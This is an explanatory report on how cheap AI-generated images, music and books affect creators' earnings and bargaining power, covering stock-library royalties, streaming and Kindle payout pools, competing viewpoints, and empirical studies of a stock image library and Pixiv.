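# How cheap synthetic content shifts income and bargaining power in creative labor markets

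## How stock libraries and streaming services pay creators

Synthetic content is work produced wholly or mainly by a generative AI system, which can turn a short written prompt into an image, a song or a book. It now appears in the same catalogs as the work of photographers, musicians and novelists. Customers find both through the same search box and often pay for both with the same monthly fee. The effect on a human creator's earnings depends heavily on how the company that runs the catalog pays. Under some payment rules, creators lose money only when a customer chooses a synthetic work instead of theirs, while under others, any listening or reading that synthetic work attracts reduces what everyone else earns.

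The marginal cost of a synthetic work, meaning the cost of making one more, approaches zero, according to Zhang and Zhang (2026), *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*. The cost of a commissioned photograph includes the photographer's fee, travel, equipment, assistants, stylists, models and editing, according to Wolff (2025), *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI*. Suno and Udio, two AI music services, produce complete songs with vocals and lyrics from a prompt, and Suno passed two million paid subscribers in February 2026, as NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports. At, say, €10 a month for 500 songs, each song would cost two cents. Shutterstock (2026), a large stock library, includes monthly AI generation credits in its unlimited-download plans, so subscribers pay nothing extra for each generated image until the credits run out. Synthetic works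 still take time to make and sell, since somebody has to try prompts, edit the result, upload it and choose the tags that let buyers find it.

### Stock images: a share of each license

A stock library is a searchable catalog of existing pictures that customers pay to use. The library issues the license, and the photographer earns a royalty, a percentage of what the customer pays. Wolff traces the trade to the 1920s. In the film era, photographers shot far more frames on assignment than the publication would print, and libraries filed the leftovers by subject for publishers to borrow. Digital cameras and online search turned this sideline into a mass market, and from the mid-2000s "microstock" companies such as iStock and Fotolia opened it to amateurs.

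*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a platform with almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay for a monthly subscription that covers a set number of images. The platform charges the same price for every image and passes 33% of the net price per license to the contributor. If a plan costs $30 a month and covers ten images, each license brings in $3 and the contributor gets about $1. Adobe's *Royalty rates for content* lists the same 33% rate for photos and illustrations, and 35% for video. Adobe's largest subscriptions cover 350 or more items a month, and their price per image is so low that the company guarantees contributors a minimum of 33 to 38 cents.

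Shutterstock has a steeper scale, paying between 15% and 40% of the license price depending on how many downloads a contributor has had that year. Everyone returns to the lowest level each January 1. Its largest subscribers may pay only 20 to 30 cents a download, according to Shutterstock's *Why am I still seeing $0.10 earnings at higher levels?* At the 15% level, a contributor's share of a 20-cent download is three cents, which the company raises to its minimum of ten cents.

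Because prices are uniform, a photographer cannot undercut a synthetic image or charge more for a picture that took a day to shoot. Both uploaders earn the same amount per sale, about a dollar. Goldberg and Lam also found that 73% of the images in their data had never sold. If the remaining 27% each sold once at that price, the average upload would earn roughly 27 cents, which is a decent return for an image generated from a prompt but a poor one for a photo that required hiring a model.

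### Stock music and the buyout

Stock music is ready-made music for videos, podcasts, advertisements and shops. A composer can license it for a royalty, as photographers do, or accept a buyout, a one-time fee in exchange for giving up most or all later royalties.

Adobe buys out images that stay permanently in its free collection. It invites contributors to nominate works and makes a single payment of ten credits, worth $10, for each of these photos. Adobe owes nothing more, however many people download the photo. At 99 cents a license, the same photo would need eleven sales to earn more, and most stock images sell far fewer times.

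In a buyout, a composer sells a track outright, which shifts the risk of its future earnings to the buyer. The composer keeps the fee even if listeners later switch to synthetic music, but gets no share if the track becomes a hit. Competition from cheap synthetic music affects the composer by lowering the price of the next buyout.

### Subscription pools

Music streaming services pay from a revenue pool, a sum shared among all the works used in a period. Spotify collects subscription fees and advertising money, then subtracts taxes, card-processing fees and sales commissions. It allocates roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to royalties, about four-fifths of that for recordings and one-fifth for songwriting. Royalties totaled $11 billion in 2025, according to TechRadar's *‘20 years ago, this industry was fighting for survival’* (2026). The money goes to rightsholders, usually a label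 or distributor, and the musician's share depends on a private contract. A traditional label keeps most of the money, while some distributors pass on nearly all of it.

Spotify divides the pool by "streamshare", its name for a pro-rata payout. A rightsholder whose tracks account for 1% of a country's streams in a month gets 1% of the recording royalties there. For a single work the rule is:

payout to a work = pool × (plays of that work ÷ all plays)

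If a streaming service divides a €1,000,000 pool equally among one billion plays, each play earns a tenth of a cent, and a track with a million plays earns €1,000. If synthetic tracks account for 3% of all plays, they earn €30,000, leaving €970,000 for human work.

If a streaming service divides a fixed pool of money by share of plays, synthetic tracks that take 3% of plays cut human creators' total income by 3%, whether they replace human plays or add to them. Suppose the pool is €1 million and there are one billion plays, so each play earns €0.001 and a human track with a million plays earns €1,000. If listeners swap some human tracks for synthetic ones, total plays and the rate stay the same, but a human track that loses 3% of its plays earns €970. If listeners instead add synthetic music to everything they already play, total plays rise to about 1.031 billion and the rate falls to about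 €0.00097, so the human track keeps its million plays but again earns €970. The loss shrinks only if the extra listening brings in more subscribers or higher fees, which would enlarge the pool.

Dilution is the fall in income per work when the number of works in use grows faster than the money paid for them. Tracks that nobody plays don't cause it. If uploaders added a hundred million synthetic tracks overnight and nobody played them, every human payout would stay the same. Krystle Delgado, an entertainment lawyer and musician whom NPR interviewed, points to the tens of thousands of AI tracks appearing on streaming services and expects them to drown out human music "by simple math". She is right that AI and human tracks draw on the same pool of money, but payouts depend on plays, so upload counts alone cannot show how much human musicians will lose.

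Uploads can still do harm indirectly by competing for places in search results and recommendations, since a human track that listeners cannot find loses plays. Some uploaders also use software to play their own tracks, and Spotify withholds royalties from the artificial streams it detects. Tens of millions of tracks on Spotify used to get between 1 and 1,000 streams a year and earn an average of three cents a month each, for a total of $40 million a year. Since April 2024, a track has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties, and the money goes to tracks that meet this threshold. The rule makes it harder to earn money by uploading huge numbers of tracks that each get few streams.

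Amazon runs a similar pool for ebooks, but pays by pages read instead of plays. In October 2026 it renamed the subscription from Kindle Unlimited to Kindle Plus, keeping the same rules and $11.99 monthly price (McNeal, 2026, *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*). Under Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, an author earns only the first time a subscriber reads or listens to a given page. In an Amazon example quoted by Authorlink, a site for writers, the fund is $10 million and subscribers read 100 million pages, so an author whose 100-page book is read in full by 100 subscribers gets $1,000, or 10 cents a page. Actual rates are lower; Written Word Media, a book-marketing company, puts the US rate for June 2025 at about $0.0043 a page, so a 300-page novel read to the end earned about $1.29.

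Unlike Spotify, Amazon does not tie its Kindle pool to a published share of revenue. It reviews the size of the fund each month, with the stated aim of making it "compelling for authors to enroll". Amazon reports that authors earned $67.0 million from the program for June 2026. If synthetic books add 3% to the pages read, Amazon can add 3% to the fund and keep human authors' earnings the same, or it can leave the fund alone and let the rate per page fall. Audiobooks narrated by Amazon's synthetic "virtual voice" already draw on the same fund as ebooks, according to Amazon.

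When a stock library pays a royalty for each license, one customer's choices don't reduce what creators earn from another's. If a blogger who would never have paid for a photograph licenses a synthetic image, no photographer's royalty shrinks. But stock libraries are also moving toward pooled payments. Shutterstock's *Unlimited Downloads Subscriber Share* divides half of each subscriber's net fee among only the items that subscriber downloaded (a user-centric payout), so each additional download leaves less for that subscriber's other downloads that month.

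### Income and bargaining power

The discussion so far covers income under fixed terms. Bargaining power is a party's ability to get good terms, and it can fall even when plays, sales and payment rules stay the same.

In a simple example, a musician's track would bring a platform €10, and each side's outside option, meaning what it would get without a deal, is zero. If they split the gain equally, the musician gets €5. Then a cheap synthetic track becomes available that would bring the platform €6. The platform's outside option is now €6, so a deal with the musician adds only €4. Splitting that equally gives the musician €2 and leaves the platform with €8. The platform still chooses the human track because it brings in more, so the musician earns €3 less even though nobody hears the synthetic one.

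In general, if V is the value of the track, p the platform's outside option and c the creator's, an equal split pays the creator c + (V − p − c) ÷ 2. Each extra euro in the platform's outside option reduces the creator's payment by 50 cents. An alternative buyer raises the payment but does not shrink the loss. If another service would pay the musician €3, the payment still falls by €3 when the substitute arrives, from €6.50 to €3.50.

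The equal split is an assumption, and it may overstate the creator's bargaining power. A platform that can dictate terms already pays no more than the creator's outside option, so a synthetic substitute can do little to lower the price further. The substitute would instead affect how many human works the platform takes.

Stock photography looks closer to that case than to a negotiation. Most sellers on the platform that Goldberg and Lam studied are individuals or firms of two or three people, Goldberg says in Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025). They accept the posted terms or leave. In June 2020, before AI image generators were in wide use, Shutterstock replaced its pay scale with the one that resets every January. Shutterstock's *Contributor Earnings Structure FAQ* lists changes in the market for creative content as one reason. Contributors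 learned of the change by email, and PetaPixel's *Shutterstock Unveiled a New Royalty Structure, and Photographers are Furious* (2020) noted that veterans with few current sales would earn much less.

Being able to sell their work elsewhere protects people in that position. Photographers kept one such alternative in 2026, when Getty Images called off its merger with Shutterstock, according to *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026) from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. Kindle authors give up some of their alternatives when they enroll an ebook in Amazon's subscription program, because Amazon forbids them to distribute the digital edition anywhere else while it is enrolled, even on their own websites.

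### Steering and self-preferencing

Steering is the use of rankings, playlists or recommendations to direct users toward some works over others. Strictly, self-preferencing means steering users toward the platform's own products, as when a library ranks pictures from its own image generator above those of its contributors. More loosely, it also includes steering users toward works that others own but that earn the platform a higher margin.

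A simple pro-rata pool gives a streaming service little financial reason to steer listeners toward particular tracks. If two-thirds of revenue goes to the pool regardless, the service pays the same total whichever outside rights holders' tracks people play. It gains a reason to steer listeners when some music costs it less. One example is Perfect Fit Content, Spotify's internal name for cheaper music that it licenses from production companies and places on its playlists.

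Outsiders have trouble observing any of this. Goldberg and Lam did not know the ranking formula of the platform they studied, which also gives its sellers AI image tools.

Steering also weakens the musician's bargaining position on the €10 track. If subscribers search for the musician by name, a synthetic substitute might bring the platform only €1, and the musician still gets half of the remaining €9, or €4.50. If they play a "relaxing piano" list that the platform fills as it likes, the substitute might bring €9, and the musician gets half of the remaining €1, or 50 cents.

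## Four views of what cheap synthetic content does to creators

Cheap synthetic content can take plays from a musician, lower what each play earns, or worsen the terms a platform offers. Musicians, authors, economists and streaming companies disagree about which of these losses matters most, and some expect creators to gain overall. Their views mostly fall into four groups. Some think that volume alone crowds out human creators. Others think that cheaper production expands the market and that audiences ignore most synthetic content. Critics of platform power blame whoever controls rankings and payouts, and say the harm began years before generative AI. Advocates of licensing think that consent and payment can make synthetic content a source of income for creators.

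### Crowding out

In October 2024 thousands of artists, including Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, Thom Yorke of Radiohead and the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, signed a petition calling unlicensed AI training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" (Fortune, 2024). The threat to livelihoods comes after training, when a model that has learned from human songs produces new ones that compete with them.

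Krystle Delgado, the lawyer who expects AI tracks to drown out human music, leads a lawsuit that rests on this connection. The plaintiff, Anthony Justice, is a country musician and full-time truck driver. In June 2025 he and his label, 5th Wheel Records, sued Suno on behalf of independent artists. In their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), they accuse Suno of copying their songs without permission to create "competing music in the exact same marketplace". Suno calls the copying fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying. Justice argues that the exception should not cover training when the output can replace the originals, citing a May 2025 report by the US Copyright Office. Suno's defense therefore gets weaker as its songs become better substitutes for human ones.

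Independent musicians have particular reason to worry. Major labels can afford to sue AI companies and own catalogs large enough to interest those companies in a deal. Independents "have been left without a seat at the table", Delgado says in WNXP's *Thousands of independent musicians join lawsuits against AI companies*. Steve Berman, whose law firm Hagens Berman has joined her cases, thinks they "stand to lose the most". Plaintiffs in a similar case allege that the companies behind Mureka, another song generator, marketed its output as "royalty-free substitutes for licensed music", according to Bloomberg Law's *Indie Artists File IP Lawsuit Over Another AI Music Platform* (2025).

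Synthetic work doesn't have to be good to have these effects. Paramveer Dhillon, who studies self-published novels on Amazon at the University of Michigan, says that most of the AI-generated books there are of low quality but that some are good enough to climb the rankings. He expects human authors to "get squeezed" (Rogelberg, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, 2026). If only one synthetic novel in a hundred could hold a reader's interest, ten thousand uploads would still give human authors a hundred new competitors, and the other 9,900 would have cost their uploaders almost nothing. Amazon points to its safeguards, which require self-publishing authors to disclose AI-generated text and limit them to three new titles a day. An account that used the full allowance could still publish 1,095 books a year.

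Speed adds to the imbalance. A human artist often needs six months to a year or more to see results on Spotify, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper on streaming and cultural labor. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band, reached nearly a million listeners there in a few weeks. Public speculation about whether the band was real probably drew some of those listeners, so its growth is a poor guide to how a typical synthetic track does.

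The case for crowding out is strongest where customers' total spending stays fixed and the extra works actually reach them.

### Expansion

Optimists doubt both conditions. They expect spending to grow as choice improves, and they expect audiences to skip what they don't like.

The economist Joel Waldfogel developed the underlying argument for an earlier fall in costs, when home recording, digital cameras and self-publishing let people release work without a label, studio or publisher. *Digital Renaissance* (2018) starts from the premise that it is hard to predict which works will succeed. If a label can afford to release ten albums and one in ten is good, listeners get one good album. If cheap equipment lets musicians release a hundred and only one in twenty is good, listeners get five. The other 95 do listeners little harm, because hardly anyone plays them.

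The argument carries over to generative AI fairly well for buyers, but it is less reassuring for creators. Many of the extra albums in Waldfogel's case came from musicians whom the labels would have passed over, so human musicians shared in the gains. When anyone can generate a song from a prompt and release it, the income may go to people who have never worked as musicians.

Samuel Goldberg, who studied the large stock image platform with H. Tai Lam, likewise thinks the benefit goes mainly to buyers. He told Waikar that buyers got more variety and bought more after AI images arrived, although many human sellers left. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," he says, which is what economists usually hope competition will do. He isn't sure whether it is bad that less competitive sellers get squeezed out. He and Lam see no case for a ban in their findings and would rather ensure that artists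 have fair access to the tools.

A committee of economists working with the US Copyright Office reached a similar position in February 2025. According to AGG's *Key Takeaways From the Copyright Office's Report on the Economic Impact*, a law firm's summary, the committee accepts that AI works may take sales from human creators, but adds that creators who use AI to work faster or better could offset the loss. The committee cites photography as a precedent, which "put many portrait artists out of business" and later made cinema possible. Society gained, but cinema did not help the portrait painters who had already lost their trade.

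Spotify's executives make the optimistic case. In May 2025 Daniel Ek, then chief executive, predicted that AI would lead more people to make music and said it was no threat to the industry, The Jakarta Post (2025) reported. Gustav Söderström, another senior executive, says AI is "giving more and more people access to be creative", according to MusicRadar. In October 2026 the company also predicted that an abundance of AI content would lead listeners to "value human artistry even more" (Houghton, *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, 2026).

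A growing payout pool could make up for dilution. Spotify's music payouts rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, according to Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception*. If a pool grows tenfold, a musician whose share of plays falls by half still earns five times as much. But most of that growth came before the first popular AI song generators, so it isn't evidence that synthetic music enlarges the pool.

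Optimists have better support for the claim that listeners ignore synthetic music. On Deezer, a French streaming service, synthetic tracks account for a far larger share of uploads than of plays. But platforms do some of the filtering. Spotify removed more than 75 million tracks in a year, Houghton reports, and in 2026 it pulled over 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of its recommendations, using skip rates and listeners' complaints to find them. Without such filters, people might hear a good deal more synthetic music, so the optimists' claim depends partly on platforms continuing to filter.

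Spotify's managers have used demand to defend another kind of cheap music, the Perfect Fit Content on the company's playlists. They argued internally that people heard it only in the background and that too little music existed for background playlists anyway. The journalist Liz Pelly reported this defense in *The Ghosts in the Machine* (2025), an investigation for Harper's Magazine, and she accepts only half of it.

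### Platform power

Pelly agrees that many listeners wouldn't notice the difference. But she rejects the claim of a shortage, because Spotify already had plenty of ambient, classical, jazz and lo-fi music. She says the company wanted Perfect Fit Content because it cost less.

Pelly traces the problem to a change in how people listen. Early Spotify users searched for a name. Later, many put on playlists such as "Deep Sleep" or "Cocktail Jazz" without knowing who was performing, which left the choice of musician to Spotify's playlist editors. Spotify presented Perfect Fit Content to those editors in 2017, years before AI song generators became popular, and human musicians recorded for it. A jazz player told her that his group could record about fifteen tracks in an hour or two, and that the usual instruction was to play more simply. Spotify denies encouraging editors to add this music or trying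 to increase its share of plays.

Pelly is concerned with bargaining power as well as lost plays. Musicians who appear under invented names have no following to help them demand better pay. One of them recorded ambient tracks for a few hundred dollars up front, and one track went on to draw millions of streams. He said of whoever can supply that many plays, "they hold the power". Pelly thinks generative AI would mostly give platforms an even cheaper supplier for playlists that are already anonymous. Without synthetic tracks, the editors could still fill "Deep Sleep" with the cheapest human pianists they could find.

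The economists Marc Bourreau and Germain Gaudin have modeled the same incentive for a subscription service that can reduce its royalty bill by recommending cheaper content more often. A supplier who knows this has a reason to accept a lower rate, even before the service changes its recommendations.

People in the book trade make similar complaints. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University and Dhillon's coauthor, partly blames the "algorithmic bubble" of online marketplaces. He told Rogelberg that when customers click on AI-generated titles, Amazon becomes more likely to display them, while a little-known author's book may not even appear among the related titles. The romance novelist Coral Hart has noticed that Amazon's algorithm favors authors who release a book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big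 Questions* (2026). She knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. Such an algorithm rewards volume from any source, including ghostwriters, but AI is the cheapest way to produce it.

*How Artists and Fans Became Powerless* (McGlynn, 2026) argues that streaming also hides the facts artists need to negotiate. Musicians can count their plays, but they cannot tell devoted fans from people who left a playlist running, and they cannot contact either group. Confidential contracts between labels and platforms hide the price of a stream. In 2020, the guitarist and producer Nile Rodgers told British MPs, "We don't even know what a stream is worth." McGlynn concludes that artists are indispensable as a group but increasingly expendable as individuals.

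Some musicians' groups combine this argument with the fear of crowding out. In October 2026, United Musicians and Allied Workers (UMAW) demanded that everyone in the industry label AI music, that streaming platforms reject it, and that the US Congress pass the Living Wage for Musicians Act, which would require platforms to pay human recording artists directly. A ban would address crowding out, but direct payment would matter even on a service with no AI music.

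Spotify can reply that it uses its control to protect musicians. Houghton reports that Spotify now labels some artist profiles as "AI Persona" and blocks them from its recommendations. But Spotify could also drop this rule. According to MusicRadar, Söderström thinks other streaming services could fill their catalogs with AI music that they generate in-house.

### Licensing

AI companies need human recordings to train their models, so the owners of those recordings have something to sell. Take the musician whose payment for a €10 track fell from €5 to €2 when the platform gained a cheap substitute. If the company that makes the substitute paid the musician €3 for the right to train on the track, the musician would again receive €5 in total.

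Collecting societies, which gather royalties for many songwriters, asked for payment early. *Global Creators and Performers Demand Creative Rights in AI Proliferation* (2023), an open letter from their international confederation, CISAC, called for fair licensing and for AI companies to pay the creators whose works they exploit. Major labels moved from suing AI companies to making deals with them. Warner Music says it is "architecting a healthy AI ecosystem on behalf of artists everywhere", according to Music Week.

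A paid add-on that Spotify is developing might turn a substitute for creators' work into income for them. It would let subscribers use AI to make covers and remixes of songs, and the songwriters and artists who take part would get a share of the money. Charlie Hellman, Spotify's head of music, says that "every creation drives listeners back to the original song". If he is right, participants earn from both the remix and extra plays of the original. If fans play the remix instead, participants' share has to make up for the lost plays.

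Musicians' organizations mostly accept this reasoning and ask who gets to give consent. In June 2026 about thirty groups, including the Music Artists Coalition in the United States, signed a letter that the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA) published in full as *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*. The groups ask for clarity, consent and compensation. They want artists to agree to each specific use and be able to refuse without penalty, and they want contracts to state the percentages that go to the creator, the label and the AI company. Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition, said in Music Business Worldwide, "The rights belong to those creators."

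The signatories particularly object to default opt-ins. They say major labels and publishers have been writing to artists under contract, telling them they are included in AI uses unless they object. Houghton's *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (2026) reports that new artists find AI clauses among the standard conditions of signing. The default sets the artist's outside option, so a label can offer very little when silence counts as consent, whereas it would have to offer something if it needed a yes. Jess Partridge of EMMA calls the result a "landgrab", Music Week reports.

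In the United States, the American Federation of Musicians, a union for players in the US and Canada, has sued Universal, Warner Records and Atlantic Records. It accuses them of licensing recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians who played on them, according to its October 2026 campaign website, *Human Made Human Paid*. The union also scheduled talks with the major labels for November 3 on a new agreement covering recording sessions. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) describes the issue as whether a company that owns a recording's copyright can bargain away interests that belong to the performers.

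Older contracts may help explain why performers worry. Under Lady Gaga's leaked contract with Interscope, the label owed her nothing from deals that licensed the label's entire catalog, according to McGlynn. AI companies have an obvious use for entire catalogs, and if one licensed a label's whole catalog, a clause like that would leave the artist with no claim on the fee.

Even honest intermediaries face what economists call the "penny problem", in which processing a payment costs more than the payment is worth. If a developer paid €100 million for a model trained on a billion works, each work would earn ten cents. According to AGG, the Copyright Office's economists discuss compulsory licensing as a way to lower these costs. The law would set a standard price, and developers could use any work by paying it. Critics object that a standard price treats very different works as interchangeable.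 Compulsory licensing would also remove the right to refuse, which the June letter's signatories consider essential.

### Where the views meet and part

Most of these positions can be true together. Goldberg thinks that AI images benefit buyers and substitute for human-made ones, and he notes that this substitution could help lawyers who argue that AI companies should pay for training. Evidence of lost sales would support both the claim that AI crowds out creators and the case for a license fee.

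The proposed remedies overlap too. Major labels license music to AI companies, and in July 2026 they also asked for a ban on AI "slop" in the world's music charts, as Tate (2026) reported in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*. The American Federation of Musicians says that it is "not here to fight technology". Even UMAW asks platforms to reject only music made entirely by AI systems that learned from existing work without consent. Read literally, that would allow music from systems whose developers obtained permission. Creators and labels also both want consent, compensation and transparency from AI companies, and artists want the same from their labels, as Complete Music Update (2026) observes.

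The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether buyers of stock images replace human work with AI images or license more of both. They also disagree about whether a flood of new works shrinks each creator's share when customers pay into a shared pool, or whether most of the new works go unplayed. Pelly and Spotify disagree about whether platforms steer listeners to cheaper music. Whether such steering weakens artists when they negotiate is a separate question.

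How much licensing helps creators depends on three things. If nobody can trace an AI output to the training works that influenced it, developers will have to divide fees by a cruder measure, such as catalog size. The money may not reach the people who made the work. And paying for training data may do little to protect creators' sales, since a song generator competes with musicians whether or not its developer bought a license.

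Critics of platform power want to change how platforms divide their revenue, which might protect human creators or might mainly move income from some of them to others. Platforms would have to agree to any such change, or a government would have to require it. Platforms have a reason to resist if cheap music saves them money, and a reason to agree if they fear losing subscribers or labels.

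## Do buyers of stock images replace human work with AI images?

Buyers replace some human work with AI images, and they also license many images they would otherwise have done without. The best evidence comes from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), Goldberg and Lam's study of a large, unnamed stock library. After the company began to admit AI images, sales of human-made images fell by 28% and total sales rose by 82%. The implications for photographers depend partly on whether buyers came to prefer other images or photographers stopped uploading theirs, and the two are hard to tell apart.

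### A library that admitted AI images to some markets

In December 2022 the library announced that contributors could sell AI images if they labeled every image made wholly or partly with AI and kept AI out of "editorial" images, which show real brands or illustrate the news. The company feared copyright trouble with AI in editorial images. The rule took effect about six months later. Goldberg and Lam trust the labels because staff and software screen every upload, and the company suspends contributors who hide their use of AI and removes all their images.

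The ban on selling AI images under brand names gave the researchers a comparison group. They treated each narrow search term as a small market and collected 1,841 of these, with about 3.3 million images by 62,000 contributors. The ban covers 395 of the terms, such as Starbucks and Chanel, but not the rest, such as "tennis ball" and "road rage". Anything that affects the whole library, such as a recession or an advertising campaign, should affect both kinds of market.

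The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. If monthly uploads rise from 40 to 90 under "tennis ball" and from 40 to 50 under "Starbucks", uploads under "tennis ball" would probably have risen by about 10 anyway, so the method attributes the other 40 to AI.

This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. They mostly did in the year before the announcement, but buyers had licensed 82% of new images in the brand markets and only 24% in the others. The markets also serve different customers, such as a picture editor who needs a Starbucks storefront and a marketer who needs any tennis ball, and a change that affects one customer's business may not affect the other's.

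The ban may also have pushed people from one group into the other. If photographers gave up on tennis balls and turned to brand pictures, the comparison would exaggerate the damage. Goldberg and Lam checked this by giving most weight to the brand markets whose pictures looked least like those in the market under study. The estimated fall in human-made uploads then shrank from 20% to 13%. Their sales table for the same check has mislabeled columns, but on the most natural reading the fall in human sales shrank from 32% to about 15%. The estimates still show a fall, but its size depends a good deal on which markets are compared.

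### How total sales can grow while each image sells less

Since every image costs the same, competition works through the chance of a sale. In Goldberg and Lam's model, buyers decide whether a search is worth their time, and they search more readily when the library is large and its pictures tend to suit them. Each buyer then looks at an image at random and licenses it if it is good enough. Artists choose between working by hand, using AI and staying out. For any one image,

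expected sales = (buyers who search ÷ images on offer) × chance that a buyer likes the image

Suppose that 1,000 buyers search a library of 1,000 human-made images, and each buyer has an even chance of finding one they like and buying it. The library makes 500 sales, or half a sale per image. Contributors then add 1,000 AI images that are just as appealing, and the bigger library attracts 1,500 buyers. Total sales rise to 750, but the average falls to 0.375 sales per image. Sales of human-made images drop from 500 to 375, so photographers lose a quarter of their sales even though no buyer prefers AI images.

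The model also allows for worse outcomes. If the AI images were poor enough, buyers would tire of searching and the whole market would shrink. If they were much cheaper to make and much better, human artists would leave the market. The library is estimated to fall between these extremes, with more sales, more choice and a lower chance that any given image sells.

### How many sales photographers lost

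Goldberg and Lam's full paper dates from May 2025. A year later, Goldberg released newer estimates in the abstract of a talk at Northwestern University, and the two versions differ noticeably.

| Change relative to markets without AI images | May 2025 paper | May 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| All images published | +119% | +136% |
| Human-made images published | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
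| Active artists with human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the paper's logarithmic estimates into percentages. Its introduction gives the rise in images as 78%, which is the raw coefficient of 0.786 read as a percentage. The correct figure is e^0.786 − 1, or 119%, as given in the paper's results section.

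The fall in human sales is similar in both versions, but the estimate of total growth is much less stable. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam knew whether buyers had ever licensed an image but not when, so they assumed that every sale happened in the month the image was published. When they spread sales over the following months, estimated total growth dropped from 48% to 13%. When they matched each market to a brand market of similar size and sales, the estimate was 26%. The fall in human sales changed little in these two checks, at 34% and 38%.

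With the 2026 figures, a market that used to make 100 sales a month now makes 182, of which 72 (about 40%) are human-made images and 110 are AI images. Photographers lost 28 sales. Even if AI images took all 28, only about a quarter of AI sales replaced a human sale, and the other 82 were additional sales for the library.

This growth may have come from rival libraries. Goldberg and Lam had data from only one library, so a buyer who used to license photographs from a rival and switched for the AI images would count as growth, even though a photographer elsewhere lost the sale.

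### Did buyers switch, or did photographers leave?

Sales of human-made images fell by 28% and the number of active human artists fell by 29%, so the artists who stayed sold about as many images each as before. This suggests that sales fell mostly because artists left. Human uploads fell by only 15%, so the average remaining artist published about 20% more images to make about the same number of sales.

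Such sums need caution because each percentage comes from a separate estimate. Goldberg and Lam also averaged over markets, counting small ones as much as large ones. If human sales fall from 10 images to 5 in one market and stay at 1,000 in another, the average decline is 25%, but photographers lose five of their 1,010 total sales.

Equal percentages would point to exit only if the artists who left had been typical sellers. Goldberg thinks they were weaker than average, since the quality of human-made images rose by 2%. He measures quality with a model trained on sales from before AI to recognize which images buyers tend to license. If the artists who left had sold half as much as the average artist, their departure would explain about 14 of the 28 lost sales. Those who stayed would have lost the other 14, or about 16% of their own sales. But the 2025 paper found that the remaining human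 sales became concentrated among fewer artists, so some of those who left or whose sales fell had been selling well.

The timing weakly suggests that human artists left first and that buyers' switching to AI images added to the losses later. In the six months between the announcement and the new rule, the number of human artists fell by 16% and sales of their images fell by 13%. One contributor asked on a forum, "how can we compete?" Few AI images were on sale then, so buyers' switching can hardly explain those early losses. After the rule took effect, the decline in artists deepened only to 22%, while the decline in sales reached 32%.

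Some of the human artists counted as leaving may have switched to AI tools instead. A photographer who switched entirely would be counted as an AI artist rather than a human one, and might have profited from the change.

The 28% fall in sales also doesn't measure the fall in income. Goldberg and Lam counted an image as sold if anyone had ever licensed it, so a picture with fifty buyers counted the same as a picture with one. They also assigned each sale to the month the contributor uploaded the image, so a photographer could lose half the income from 5,000 old pictures without changing the estimate.

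The inflow has continued since. The photographer Robert Kneschke counted about 313 million AI images and 342 million other works on Adobe Stock, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). The estimates of lost sales cover only about the first year and a half after the announcement, when AI images were scarcer and generally worse than they are now.

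### Pictures of people and niche subjects

The 2025 paper also compares different kinds of market. The percentages below again convert its estimates.

| Type of market | All images | Human-made images | All sales | Human-made sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly pictures of people | +145% | −17% | +59% | −32% |
| Other subjects | +87% | −23% | +33% | −31% |
| Niche (374 images or fewer) | +163% | −13% | +63% | −23% |
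| Large (more than 374 images) | +85% | −25% | +35% | −38% |

Pictures of recognizable people need a signed release from the model. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this requirement helps photographers distinguish themselves, since an AI-generated face may resemble a real person who never gave permission. Fewer human artists left these markets than others, but their sales fell just as much. Releases may therefore have given photographers a reason to stay without protecting their earnings.

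The evidence on niche subjects is mixed. Small markets are "particularly at risk", according to the abstract of the 2025 paper, and AI images arrived there in greater proportion. The chance that a new human-made image would sell also fell further, by about 7 percentage points compared with 4 in large markets. Yet human uploads, artists and sales all fell less in niches than in large markets, so people working in niches seem to have kept more of their business.

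Goldberg's newer work fits that pattern. He finds that AI images cluster in a narrow range of looks and subjects, and that human artists have responded by moving into niches. Those niches may not stay safer. A small market may attract less attention from AI sellers only at first, and it cannot absorb every photographer who leaves a large one.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

A second natural comparison comes from Pixiv, a Japanese-run site where more than 100 million users share anime and manga-style art. Viewing is free, and artists earn money by turning viewers into paying subscribers, taking commissions and selling books. On October 3, 2022, an American company launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated.

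Only about 4% of new comics were AI-generated. The generator drew a character's hair or clothes slightly differently each time, which hardly matters in a single picture but spoils a story told over many panels. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) therefore uses comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators. It covers every illustration and comic posted between April 2021 and March 2023, about 10.5 million in all, and follows some 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who were active before the generator's launch. Fewer than 0.5% of these artists switched to posting mainly AI images, and newcomers posted nearly all the AI work. AI newcomers who made illustrations uploaded about 15 posts a month, while established illustrators averaged 1.6.

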